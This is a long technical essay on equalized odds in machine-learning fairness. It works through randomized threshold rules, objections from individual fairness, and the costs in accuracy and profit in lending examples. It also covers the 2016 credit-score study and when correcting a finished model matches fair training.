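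The running example shows why continuity matters. Group a's thresholds give TPRs of 50, 75 and 90 percent, and group b's gives 70 percent, so no pair of informative fixed thresholds equalizes them. The solution with the lowest expected loss keeps group b's threshold and accepts 80 percent of group a's upper middle band at random. Group a then has a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 18 percent, and 25.2 percent of decisions are wrong. The random draw affects 190 people instead of 400.

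Finer scores leave little need for randomization. An example in Fairlearn's documentation equalizes the TPR between men and women in a model of hospital readmission, where a positive prediction means that the patient will return. Women with scores between 0.096 and 0.110 have a 37 percent chance of a positive prediction. Men with scores between 0.099 and 0.104 have a 0.2 percent chance, so the rule for men is almost a fixed threshold.

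When scores are coarse, randomizing can help even with demographic parity. Agarwal and Deshpande give an example in which the model cannot tell the members of one group apart. A fixed rule can then accept both groups at the same rate only by accepting everyone or refusing everyone, and either choice is wrong half the time. A rule that accepts half of each group, using a coin flip in the group whose members look alike, is wrong 37.5 percent of the time.

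### Many lotteries, the same error rates

The error rates alone don't determine who is subject to the random draw, because a group can usually reach a target inside its hull in many ways. For their credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues chose the band that contained the fewest people. Jiang and Dobriban instead look for the mixture of thresholds that changes the fewest original decisions. These goals can conflict, as shown by four rules for group a that all accept 420 repayers and 120 defaulters on average.

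| Rule | Chance for top band | Upper middle | Lower middle | Bottom | People facing a draw | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 400 | 200 |
| Rising chances | 100% | 59% | 27% | 12% | 660 | 166 |
| Fairlearn's method | 86% | 86% | 33% | 6% | 1,000 | 158 |
| Fewest changes | 88% | 88% | 15% | 15% | 1,000 | 135 |

The coin flip leaves the fewest people's outcomes to chance but changes the most decisions. The last rule changes the fewest because it usually applies the middle threshold and only occasionally accepts or refuses someone regardless of score. Those decisions are often very bad, so fewer are needed to bring group a's accuracy down to the required level.

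Fairlearn's method starts from the point on the group's upper edge directly above the target, here (0.3, 0.8). It then ignores the score for a fixed share of applicants, here 20 percent, and accepts each of them with a probability equal to the target FPR. In the hospital example, equalizing the odds by race requires ignoring the score for 45 percent of Asian patients and 7 percent of white patients, and giving each of them a 51 percent chance of a positive prediction. According to the documentation, such a baseline chance is unacceptable in some uses. A lender that expects the library to randomize only borderline cases would also refuse some of its best applicants in group a.

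Hardt and colleagues say that two thresholds are always enough to reach a point in the hull. This holds for a continuous curve but can fail when a score has few values. If the target had been a TPR of 72 percent at the same FPR, no mix of two of group a's thresholds would have reached it. error-parity's *Core concepts* describes a method that handles such cases by mixing at most two thresholds and, where necessary, a random classifier that ignores the score.

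### The objection from similar people

The coin flip gives people in group a's two middle bands the same chance of a loan, even though 79 percent of those in the upper middle band would repay and 43 percent of those in the lower middle band would. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) object to this practice, which they call "fixed randomisation".

They applied it to the credit data that Hardt and colleagues had used, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50 percent chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. For an applicant between the two thresholds, a better score brought no benefit until it crossed the upper one.

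Small and colleagues express the problem as a limit on how fast chances may change with the score r:

|chance(r₁) − chance(r₂)| ≤ L × |r₁ − r₂|.

This is a version of Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness condition, with distance measured by the difference in scores. At either threshold, the chance of a positive prediction jumps between scores that are arbitrarily close, so no finite L satisfies the condition.

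They also object that the groups get different odds. Some black applicants had a 97.2 percent chance, which no white applicant could have, and no black applicant could have a 50 percent chance. They propose a criterion of "equalised individual odds", under which any chance open to someone in one group must be open to someone in every other group. They acknowledge that this requirement is weak. It doesn't require two people with the same risk to have the same chance, which equalized odds generally rules out.

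### A lottery with rising chances

Their repair, "preferential randomisation", replaces the flat chance with one that climbs continuously from 0 at the lower threshold, t₀, to 100 percent at the upper one, t₁. In the simplest version, two straight lines meet at the score

τ = t₀ + (1 − p) × (t₁ − t₀),

where the chance equals p, the probability that the coin flip would have used. With thresholds of 40 and 60 and p = 80 percent, the chance rises quickly to 80 percent at a score of 44 and then slowly to 100 percent at 60. Other versions use smoother curves.

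This choice of τ keeps the average chance across the band at p, but that average gives every score in the band equal weight. Repayers and defaulters are not spread evenly along the score scale, so the lender generally has to refit the thresholds and p to equalize the error rates.

Refitting can increase the number of people who face a random draw. In the running example, suppose the lender accepts all of group a's top band and refuses all of its bottom band. Two equations then determine the chances of acceptance for the two middle bands, and the only solution is 50 percent for both. Favouring the upper middle band would make the decisions too accurate to match group b's. The lender can offset this by also giving the bottom band some chance, as the rule with rising chances does, but then 660 people face a draw.

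On the credit data, Small and colleagues found that their curves changed accuracy by at most 0.016 percentage points and kept the error rates almost exactly equal. Depending on the curve, the white applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25. They found similarly small changes in accuracy on the COMPAS data. There, fixed randomisation had given every white man with a score from 24 up to 41 the same 11.6 percent chance of a high-risk label, although men at the top of that range were nearly twice as likely to reoffend as men at the bottom.

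So the repair reduces accuracy very little, but it is less complete than the paper suggests. Small and colleagues admit that a finite limit L need not be small. For black applicants, one of their curves rises by 42 percentage points over a single point of credit score at its steepest, and even the gentlest curve rises by 9 at its steepest.

The group with the least accurate predictions also gets no smoothing. Hispanic applicants had the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, so they kept a single threshold of 30, where the chance of approval jumps from 0 to 100 percent. Any lottery would push this group below the common point, because it has no accuracy to spare. Its members can never have a 50 percent chance of approval, while members of the other groups can, so the rule as a whole fails the paper's test of equalised individual odds. In the COMPAS data, African-American men were the group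 left with a single threshold.

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, takes the similarly qualified view that adjusting thresholds mainly serves group fairness, and that smoothness constraints partly align it with individual fairness.

### What can be said for randomizing

The objection is to chances that stay flat across a range of scores and then jump. A tiny difference in score can change someone's chance by 50 percentage points under the coin flip, and by 100 under an ordinary fixed threshold. Drawing the threshold from a wide range of values gives people with similar scores similar chances, and *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proposes randomized thresholds for this purpose.

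There is also a moral case for lotteries. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have a claim to a good even when there isn't enough for everyone. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it directly to one of them overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives both a chance. Broome extends this to unequal claims, arguing that people with stronger claims should have better chances but that slightly weaker claims should still count.

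Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain. In a standard census dataset for predicting income, 95 percent of people have the same recorded features as both someone with a high income and someone with a low one. A fixed rule makes the same mistakes every time, which does more harm when many institutions use the same model. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring software. If three lenders share a score and a threshold, all three refuse anyone just below it, whereas if each flips its own coin for people in the band, all three refuse only one in eight of them.

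This supports lotteries in general better than it supports the one that equalized odds requires. If the probability of repaying measures an applicant's claim, the coin flip violates both of Broome's conditions, because it treats the two middle bands alike and gives the bottom band no chance. The rule with rising chances meets both conditions within group a, but neither rule meets both between the groups. Everyone in group b's upper band, where 61 percent would repay, gets a loan, while people in group a's upper middle band, where 79 percent would repay, face a draw. The draw is meant to make group a's error rates as bad as group b's, not to respect anyone's claim. And Jain and colleagues are writing about scarce goods, whereas a lender can often fund every loan it expects to be profitable.

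Randomized decisions also cause practical problems. Agarwal and Deshpande mention that the same person may get different decisions on different occasions. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) acknowledges that some uses require a fixed rule, even if it is somewhat less accurate or slightly violates the fairness constraint. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, studied how closely a fixed rule can approximate a random one.

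A lender could replace the coin with the last digit of a permanent customer number, and accept people in the band if their digit is even. Reapplying would then make no difference, and the error rates would stay about the same if the digits are unrelated to repayment. But two people with identical scores could still get opposite decisions, now permanently. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that the procedure of Cotter and colleagues has the same weakness, typically giving similar people very different predictions, and looks for fixed rules that avoid it.

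## What equalized odds costs in accuracy and profit

Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, however the lender randomizes its decisions. The lender can therefore use only rates that are achievable even for the group the score predicts worst, and this limit determines how much accuracy and profit it loses.

How much equalized odds reduces accuracy and profit depends on how a model's errors are distributed across groups as well as on how many it makes. Suppose two groups are equally large, half of each would repay, and a model misclassifies 10 percent of the repayers and 10 percent of the defaulters in both. Its decisions already satisfy equalized odds, so imposing the criterion reduces neither accuracy nor profit. A second model classifies everyone in one group correctly but misclassifies 20 percent of the repayers and 20 percent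 of the defaulters in the other. Its overall error rate is also 10 percent, but equalized odds requires an FPR of 20 percent and a TPR of 80 percent in both groups, which doubles the error rate. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) compares two such models for a decision maker whose rule cannot use group membership. With the second model, the only rules that then satisfy equalized odds are those that ignore the model's output.

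### Who loses and who gains

In the coin-flip example, the score sorts group a into four bands and group b into only two, and equalizing the rates changes nothing for group b. In group a, on average, 95 people in the upper middle band lose their loans, 75 of whom would have repaid, and 105 riskier applicants in the lower middle band gain loans, 45 of whom will repay. The bank ends up with 30 fewer good loans and 40 more bad ones. If it gains $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, its profit from group a falls from $79,000 to $42,000.

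Equalized odds can also leave repayers in both groups worse off. In the first lending example, with four score values and 500 people in each group, the common threshold of 0.5 produces 204 wrong decisions. The minimum under equalized odds is 250, and two very different rules achieve it.

| Rule | TPR, a / b | FPR, a / b | Repayers with loans, a / b | Defaulters with loans, a / b | Wrong decisions |
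|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 88% / 72% | 38% / 12% | 264 / 144 | 76 / 36 | 204 |
| Strict equalized odds | 60% / 60% | 10% / 10% | 180 / 120 | 20 / 30 | 250 |
| Lenient equalized odds | 88% / 88% | 38% / 38% | 264 / 176 | 76 / 114 | 250 |

The strict rule takes loans away from 108 people who would have repaid, 24 of them in group b. The lenient rule doesn't change lending to group a, but gives loans to 32 more repayers and 78 more defaulters in group b. The lender has no reason to prefer either rule on accuracy, but it earns $55,000 under the strict rule and loses $1,000 under the lenient one. It would therefore choose the strict rule, which earns 14 percent less than the $64,000 maximum possible without a fairness requirement.

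### The charge of levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a natural result of how developers enforce fairness criteria. Requiring equal TPRs, for example, doesn't set how high they must be. A developer who looks for the most accurate model that meets the requirement will change the decisions the original model was least sure of, since those changes sacrifice the least accuracy. Some of these changes help the group with the lower TPR, and others hurt the group with the higher one. The paper calls the outlook behind this "strict egalitarianism by default", because it treats equality between groups as the only thing worth measuring.

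Their main example is a system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first flag more Black patients as high risk, stopping when further false alarms would be unacceptable. They can close the remaining gap only by relabelling some white patients as low risk, which leaves more cancers undetected in white patients without detecting any more in Black patients.

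To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from the software toolkits Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The gaps narrowed because the worse-off group did better and the better-off group did worse. This is limited evidence against equalized odds in particular, since the examples used methods that act before or during training, not the 2016 post-processing method. Mittelstadt and colleagues also concede that such results cannot show whether the losses were necessary.

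Some would replace equal error rates with a floor, such as a minimum true positive rate for every group. In the coin-flip example, a floor of 75 percent leaves group a's decisions unchanged, and one sixth of group b's lower band get loans. The overall error rate is 29.0 percent, slightly below the 30.0 percent under equalized odds, but only 20 of the 90 new borrowers would repay. A floor is easier to defend in cancer screening, where a false positive means an unnecessary scan, than in lending, where it means a default on someone's credit record.

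Another proposal keeps the fairness criterion and also requires that no group's error rise. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a comparison of methods for models that interpret images, adopts this no-harm condition to avoid a "race to the bottom". In the coin-flip example, no adjustment of the existing score can meet both requirements, because every pair of rates achievable for group b would make at least 30 percent of group a's decisions wrong, up from 23 percent.

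### The reply that the cost is an incentive

Hardt and colleagues argue that the profit lost under equalized odds gives the lender a reason to collect better data on the group whose outcomes it predicts worst. Without a fairness requirement, collecting better data on a small group may not be worth the effort. Under equalized odds, the loss from predicting that group's outcomes badly no longer shrinks with the group's size.

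The coin-flip example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 10,000 applicants come from group a and 100 from group b. If better data gave group b the same ROC curve as group a, an unconstrained lender would make 8 fewer mistakes, while a lender bound by equalized odds would make 708 fewer, 700 of them in group a. The lender bound by equalized odds therefore also has a strong reason to discourage the 100 people in group b from applying.

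Hardt and colleagues don't measure whether lenders respond to this incentive, and their own advice weakens the argument. They recommend the correction only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. By then, lenders can do little in response to the incentive, and the people in group a lose their loans with no prospect that the score will improve. The argument also doesn't answer the cancer example, where the developers have already done what they can with their data.

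### Why better prediction helps equalized odds but not demographic parity

Equalized odds lowers accuracy and profit when a model predicts some groups less accurately than others, while demographic parity lowers them when base rates differ. A better model can eliminate the loss from equalized odds but not the loss from demographic parity. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a limit on the accuracy of any model that satisfies demographic parity.

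Let π be a group's base rate and q its acceptance rate. If a lender accepts more people than would repay, the surplus must consist of wrongly accepted defaulters. If it accepts fewer, it must have refused at least that many repayers. Either way,

error rate ≥ |q − π|.

The two kinds of mistake partly cancel in the difference q − π, but they add up in the error rate. Demographic parity makes q the same in both groups, so

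error_a + error_b ≥ |π_a − q| + |q − π_b| ≥ |π_a − π_b|.

The last step holds because the distance from π_a to π_b is at most the distance from π_a to q plus the distance from q to π_b. The argument applies to any model, however accurate, so with base rates of 60 and 40 percent, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points even if the lender knows exactly who will repay.

A perfect predictor can reach this limit by accepting everyone who would repay in group a and making all its mistakes in group b. The limit weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes. If group b makes up 5 percent of applicants, a 20 percent error rate there adds one percentage point to the overall error rate, so a low overall rate can hide a high error rate in a small group.

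Equalized odds lets acceptance rates differ, which weakens the limit. The same argument then gives

error_a + error_b ≥ |π_a − π_b| − acceptance gap.

Under equalized odds, the acceptance gap between groups with base rates π_a and π_b is |π_a − π_b| × (TPR − FPR) for any decision no worse than chance. The two groups' error rates must sum to at least the base-rate gap minus the acceptance gap, or |π_a − π_b| × (1 − TPR + FPR), which falls to zero as prediction becomes perfect. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* uses this to explain how equalized odds avoids the minimum error that demographic parity imposes when base rates differ, and adds that avoiding it does not by itself make the errors small.

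*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a sharper result for decisions that satisfy equalized odds. If p is the share of all applicants who would repay, then

overall error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − acceptance gap / |π_a − π_b|).

Suppose half of all applicants would repay and the two groups' repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points. Under equalized odds, a 12-point gap in acceptance rates means at least 20 percent of decisions are wrong, and a 4-point gap means at least 40 percent are wrong.

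The next table compares the two criteria for two groups of equal size with base rates of 60 and 40 percent. The model outputs only yes or no. Within each group it misclassifies repayers and defaulters at the same rate, but it makes twice as many mistakes in group b. The last three columns show the lowest overall error rate the lender can reach by adjusting the predictions.

| Model's error rate, a / b | No requirement | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
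|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| 10% / 20% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5% / 10% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| 0% / 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

Equalized odds adds 10 points to the error rate with the weakest model and nothing with a perfect one, while demographic parity adds 1.5 points with the weakest model and 10 with a perfect one. Equalized odds therefore compares better here as prediction improves, but a lender with a poor model may make far fewer errors with demographic parity.

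### The credit-score study of 2016

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) credits Hardt, Price and Srebro with showing that equalized odds and equal opportunity reduce accuracy only negligibly, which is a stronger claim than their case study supports. The study used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, which their paper treats as FICO scores, and covered four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black. The imagined lender breaks even on people with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. Hardt and colleagues calculated how much of the highest possible profit the lender could keep under each policy.

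| Policy | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | nothing, and thresholds may differ by race | 100% |
| Race-blind | one threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | equal TPRs and equal FPRs | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | equal acceptance rates | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity reduced this lender's profit by less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did, and equalized odds reduced it by more than twice as much as equal opportunity did. The scores were most accurate for white people, who were also the majority. Equal opportunity let the lender keep using that accuracy to avoid white defaulters, but equalized odds did not, so it worsened decisions about the largest group. Equalized odds also made the lender more cautious overall, and people in every group who would not have defaulted found it slightly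 harder to get a loan.

The race-blind policy gave up almost no profit, but among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Under demographic parity, Black people in this group were more likely to qualify.

These percentages are more useful as an illustration than as an estimate of what a bank would lose. The 18 percent default rate at the break-even score covers all of a person's accounts, while the chance of default on a single new loan at that score was only about 2 percent. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly.

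*Classification* reanalyses the same Federal Reserve data and notes that they include both a score and an outcome for only 174,047 people, about three quarters of them white. The published data are aggregates, so nobody could retrain the score to meet a fairness criterion. The original study may therefore overstate the costs, which is one reason the textbook doesn't repeat the profit figures.

### A different ranking

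Demographic parity was the most expensive criterion in the credit data, but it costs less than equalized odds in the coin-flip example. For each requirement, the table gives the lowest error rate and the highest profit for the bank that gains $300 or loses $700 on each loan. The rule that minimizes errors is often not the one that maximizes profit.

| Requirement | Error rate, group a | Error rate, group b | Overall error rate | Highest profit |
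|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 30.0% | 26.5% | $79,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 25.2% | 30.0% | 27.6% | $33,600 |
| Demographic parity | 23.0% | 33.9% | 28.4% | about $31,000 |
| Equalized odds | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | $0 |

Parity lowers accuracy fairly little here because the most accurate unconstrained rule already accepts 53 percent of group a and 46 percent of group b. The lender can close the gap with 70 more loans in group b, although about 54 of them would go to defaulters. Equalized odds lowers accuracy much more, since the score is far less informative about group b.

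The fairness constraints reduce profit more sharply than accuracy. Without them, the bank lends to nobody in group b, where even the upper band has only a 61 percent chance of repaying. Equal opportunity and demographic parity both make it lend there at a loss, but its profit from group a more than covers that loss. Under equalized odds, the losses in group b cancel all the profit from group a.

The best rule under equalized odds can never be more accurate or more profitable than the best rule under equal opportunity, because every rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity. Where demographic parity ranks depends on how far apart the groups' acceptance rates start, how uneven the predictions are, and what each mistake costs.

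### Recent measurements

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of a calibrated risk score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. Setting a separate threshold for each group equalizes their error rates but lowers overall accuracy from 75.1 to 72.9 percent. Among people in the second group who are labelled high risk, the share labelled correctly falls from 68.5 to 53.9 percent.

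In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's version of the 2016 method to real data. The study covered eight prediction tasks from seven independent data sources, in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health and education. Narla used two or three models for each task, making 21 combinations in all. When the method targeted equalized odds, the gap in error rates shrank in 15 combinations and grew in six. Of the 14 combinations that began with a gap above 10 percentage points, only four ended below that threshold, all on the same law-school data.

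Much of this disappointing record comes from how the study chose and tested the thresholds:

- **Very small groups:** the COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's initial gap was 100 percentage points with these groups included and 29.6 points without them.
- **Reused training data:** the study set thresholds on the same records that had trained the models. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, had almost memorized those records, so the thresholds worked poorly on new people. In two tasks where targeting demographic parity had made a random forest's acceptance gap worse, choosing the thresholds on separate records made the gap smaller instead.

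Alongside the demographic parity results, Narla reports the loss in accuracy for the five tasks where the software computed it. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points on COMPAS and on census income data, but by 14.8 and 15.9 points for two of the three law-school models. The third law-school model lost only 1 point while closing nearly as much of the acceptance gap as the other two.

Part of these losses comes from a change in objective, not from the fairness constraint. The original models used a default threshold, while the adjusted ones were tuned for balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. The study did not compare them with an unconstrained model tuned for balanced accuracy.

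The change of aim probably also explains a result on Lending Club loans. One model had flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The adjustment brought that ratio close to 1, but it did so by flagging about 40 percent of borrowers in every quartile. The original model had flagged fewer than 4 percent of borrowers, and 20 percent actually defaulted. A lender using the new predictions would refuse far more people at every income level, but an auditor who checked only the ratio would judge the adjustment successful.

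Jiang and Dobriban measured how much accuracy is lost when several fairness criteria are enforced together. They trained neural networks on COMPAS, with two groups, and on the ACSIncome census data, with five. They then used their own method to adjust the predictions, aiming to keep the gaps between groups in acceptance rate, TPR, FPR and positive predictive value all within 5 percentage points. They compared this with another post-processing method that targets equalized odds alone. The figures are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

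| Adjustment | Accuracy on COMPAS | Accuracy on ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 79% |
| Equalized odds alone | 67% | 78% |
| All four criteria | 61% | 69% |
| All four, chosen with the test outcomes known | 62% | 69% |

Approximate equalized odds lowered accuracy by only one percentage point on each dataset, though the competing method didn't fully reach its target. On COMPAS, that method cut the TPR gap from 27 to 9 points and the FPR gap from 19 to 4. Meeting all four criteria lowered accuracy by 7 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. In the last row, even a rule chosen using the true outcomes was no more than a point more accurate, so a better adjustment of the same scores could hardly have improved the result. Three of the four average gaps stayed within the 5-point target, while the gap in positive predictive values averaged 7 points.

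Most of the extra loss of accuracy appears to come from adding predictive parity. When the same competing method was used for demographic parity alone, it also lost only a point of accuracy, and on COMPAS it left gaps of 6 points or less in acceptance rates, TPRs and FPRs. But it widened the gap in positive predictive values from 7 to 15 points.

A further test on ACSIncome limited the gaps between groups to 10 points in the TPR, in the positive predictive value and in the share of refused people who belonged in the positive class. Accuracy fell from 78 percent to 57 percent at best. The FPR gap, which this test did not limit, grew from 9 points to at least 57.

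## When correcting a finished model is as good as training a fair one

A lender could also pursue equalized odds earlier, by changing the training data (pre-processing) or by building the requirement into training (in-processing). Both can draw on every feature, whereas a derived predictor uses only the model's output and the group. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing can still do as well if the score is good enough.

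### Why the best score is enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro's theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal score, the true probability of repayment given an applicant's features and group. Among all decision rules that satisfy equalized odds, at least one with the smallest expected loss depends only on this score, the group and a random draw. A lender with the Bayes-optimal score can therefore ignore fairness during training, correct the decisions afterwards, and still achieve the smallest expected loss that equalized odds allows.

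The proof turns any fair rule that uses applicants' features into one that uses only their group and score. When someone from group a with a score of 0.6 applies, the lender ignores that person's features and applies the original rule to the features of another person, chosen at random from those with the same group and score.

Suppose 100 people in group a have a score of 0.6. Of these, 70 are salaried and 30 are self-employed, and the original rule accepts only the salaried ones. Since everyone has a 60 percent chance of repaying, the rule accepts 42 repayers and 28 defaulters on average. Under the new rule, each of the 100 has a 70 percent chance of drawing a salaried person's features and getting a loan. The lender again accepts 42 repayers and 28 defaulters on average, though not necessarily the same people.

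This works because, once the lender knows the group and the true probability, the features contain no further information about who will repay. The redraw therefore doesn't change how often each combination of decision, group and outcome occurs. The expected loss and the error rates depend only on these frequencies, so they stay the same too. The argument also covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and any other criterion that uses only the decision, group and outcome.

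Correcting a finished model can do worse than training a fair one even when the model's score is calibrated. Suppose the 60 percent were an average, with half of the 100 people having an 80 percent chance of repaying and the other half a 40 percent chance. A rule that used the features to accept the better half would lend to 40 repayers and 10 defaulters. After the redraw, everyone would have a 50 percent chance of being accepted, and the lender would accept 30 repayers and 20 defaulters.

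The proof also needs a binary outcome, so that a single number can capture all the information the features give about it. With more than two outcomes, the lender needs a probability for each. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* works out the best rule for that case, among rules that don't use the group at decision time. It gives one method for use during training and another that adjusts a finished model's probabilities, and proves that both approach the same best trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the data grow.

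### How close the score has to be

Nobody has the Bayes-optimal score, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from using a different one. Their bound uses the conditional Kolmogorov distance, d, between the two scores. At any threshold, the two scores may put different shares of a group's repayers, or of its defaulters, above it. The distance d is the largest such difference across all thresholds, groups and repayment outcomes.

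If neither kind of mistake costs more than 1, the best equalized-odds rule derived from the imperfect score satisfies

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d.

This is because a small d means that each group's ROC curve lies close to the curve it would have under the Bayes-optimal score, so the range of true and false positive rates achievable for both groups shrinks only slightly.

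The constant in the published bound is larger than necessary. If the lender takes the thresholds that give the best common point under the Bayes-optimal score and applies them to the imperfect score, each group's FPR rises by at most d and its TPR falls by at most d. With some randomization, both groups can reach the point where FPR is exactly d higher and TPR exactly d lower, or a lottery that is at least as good. The expected loss then rises by at most P(Y = 0) × d + P(Y = 1) × d = d. For a distance of 5 percentage points, the extra error is therefore at most 5 points, compared with 14 under the published bound.

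Even the tighter bound can greatly overstate the loss. In the first lending example, adding 0.01 to everyone's score would create a distance of 60 points, because 60 percent of group b's defaulters share the score 0.1 and would all move past a threshold at that value. Yet the lender could undo the change without any loss by moving its thresholds. A lender also can't use the bound to certify its own model, because computing the distance requires the Bayes-optimal score. The bound does give a reason to expect that fairness training has less to add when the score is better.

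### A model that keeps too little

A model can be as accurate as possible and still be a bad starting point for correction. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which correction leaves a very accurate model no better than guessing. Nathan Srebro, who co-invented the 2016 method, is a co-author.

In their example, half of all applicants would repay. Group membership matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and a single yes-or-no feature matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is between 0 and 1/4. Among people with the same outcome, the feature is unrelated to the group. With ε = 0.1, the group matches the outcome 90 percent of the time and the feature matches it 80 percent of the time. The expected counts for 1,000 applicants follow.

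| Group | Feature | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | favourable | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| a | unfavourable | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| b | favourable | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| b | unfavourable | 10 | 360 | 3% |

Suppose the developers train a yes-or-no model to make as few mistakes as possible, that is, to minimize 0-1 loss. Whatever their feature, everyone in group a is more likely than not to repay, and everyone in group b is more likely than not to default. The best model therefore ignores the feature, accepts all of group a and refuses all of group b, and it is wrong 10 percent of the time.

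The model's predictions now contain no information beyond the group, so post-processing can equalize the odds only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan. Half the decisions are then wrong on average, whatever that chance is. A rule that followed the feature would have a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds exactly and be wrong only 20 percent of the time. In general, the best fair rule has an error rate of at most 2ε, while the corrected model has an error rate of at least 0.5.

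This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, because the theorem starts from the probabilities in the last column, and the model kept only whether each one was above one half. With the probabilities, the lender could accept people with a probability above 80 percent in group a and above 20 percent in group b, which is the same as following the feature and needs no random draw.

Whether correction is as good as fair training therefore depends on the training objective. Woodworth and colleagues note that the optimality result extends from squared error to any strictly convex loss, including the logarithmic loss that logistic regression minimizes. Like squared error, logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. The result does not extend to the hinge loss used by support vector machines, which is convex but not strictly convex. In the same example, the best fair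 rule has a hinge loss of at most 4ε, while the corrected model has a hinge loss of 1.

A good objective may still not help if the model is too simple. In another version of the example, the developers minimize squared error with a linear model that can use only one input. They choose group membership because it predicts slightly better than the feature, and correcting the model again leaves a constant prediction. Its squared error is 1/4, whereas a fair model using the feature would achieve 2ε − 4ε², or 0.16 when ε = 0.1.

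The same thing happens if the developers can use both inputs but must keep the coefficients small, a common way to prevent overfitting. Woodworth and colleagues limit the coefficients' total size to 1/2 − 2ε, and for ε between 2/25 and 1/4 the best model puts all the weight on the group. They give the fair alternative's squared error as at most 1/16 + 3ε/2 + 3ε². The last sign should probably be a minus, which would make the bound about 0.18 when ε = 0.1. With the plus sign, the bound exceeds 1/4 for larger values of ε and so wouldn't show any advantage for those values.

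The example requires base rates of 90 and 10 percent when ε = 0.1, and close to 75 and 25 percent even at the mildest permitted setting. It also requires group membership to be the single best predictor of repayment, which is unlikely in a credit model with dozens of financial features. But a lender that buys yes-or-no predictions has lost information in the same way, though less drastically.

### What fairness training can add in principle

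Every rule that post-processing can produce is also a rule based on the features and the group, so training for fairness allows at least as many rules. Tang and Zhang prove that post-processing a yes-or-no prediction amounts to training for fairness with the extra restriction that, among people in the same group with the same original prediction, repayers and defaulters must have equal chances of acceptance.

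In Woodworth's example, the model predicts repayment for everyone in group a. The restriction rules out the feature-based rule, which accepts 80 percent of the repayers in that group and 20 percent of the defaulters. If the model gave the Bayes-optimal score instead of a yes-or-no prediction, the restriction would not make the result any worse, because people with the same score and group do not differ in any observable way that helps predict repayment.

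In principle, fairness training is therefore never worse than correcting a finished model, if the developers know the true distribution and can find the best rule. But Woodworth and colleagues prove that even for linear models, learning a nearly fair and nearly optimal rule takes exponential time in the worst case, under a standard assumption from complexity theory. Practical methods use approximations, which can do worse than correcting a good score.

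Woodworth and colleagues suggest relaxing the criterion so that training becomes manageable. Their substitute, "equalized correlations", constrains only covariances:

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A).

For linear models and squared error, they show that correcting the best unconstrained model is again as good as training with the constraint. The relaxed criterion is weaker than equalized odds, but the two coincide if the features, the group and the outcome jointly follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which is impossible when the outcome is yes-or-no.

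Training for fairness doesn't remove the need for random decisions either, since fixed rules rarely satisfy equalized odds exactly. But if the features are unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome, as in Woodworth's example, any fixed rule that uses only those features satisfies it. For numerical outcomes such as income, Tang and Zhang describe a family of linear models that can't satisfy equalized odds unless the noise in the data is Gaussian, although randomized predictions can.

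### What a finite sample allows

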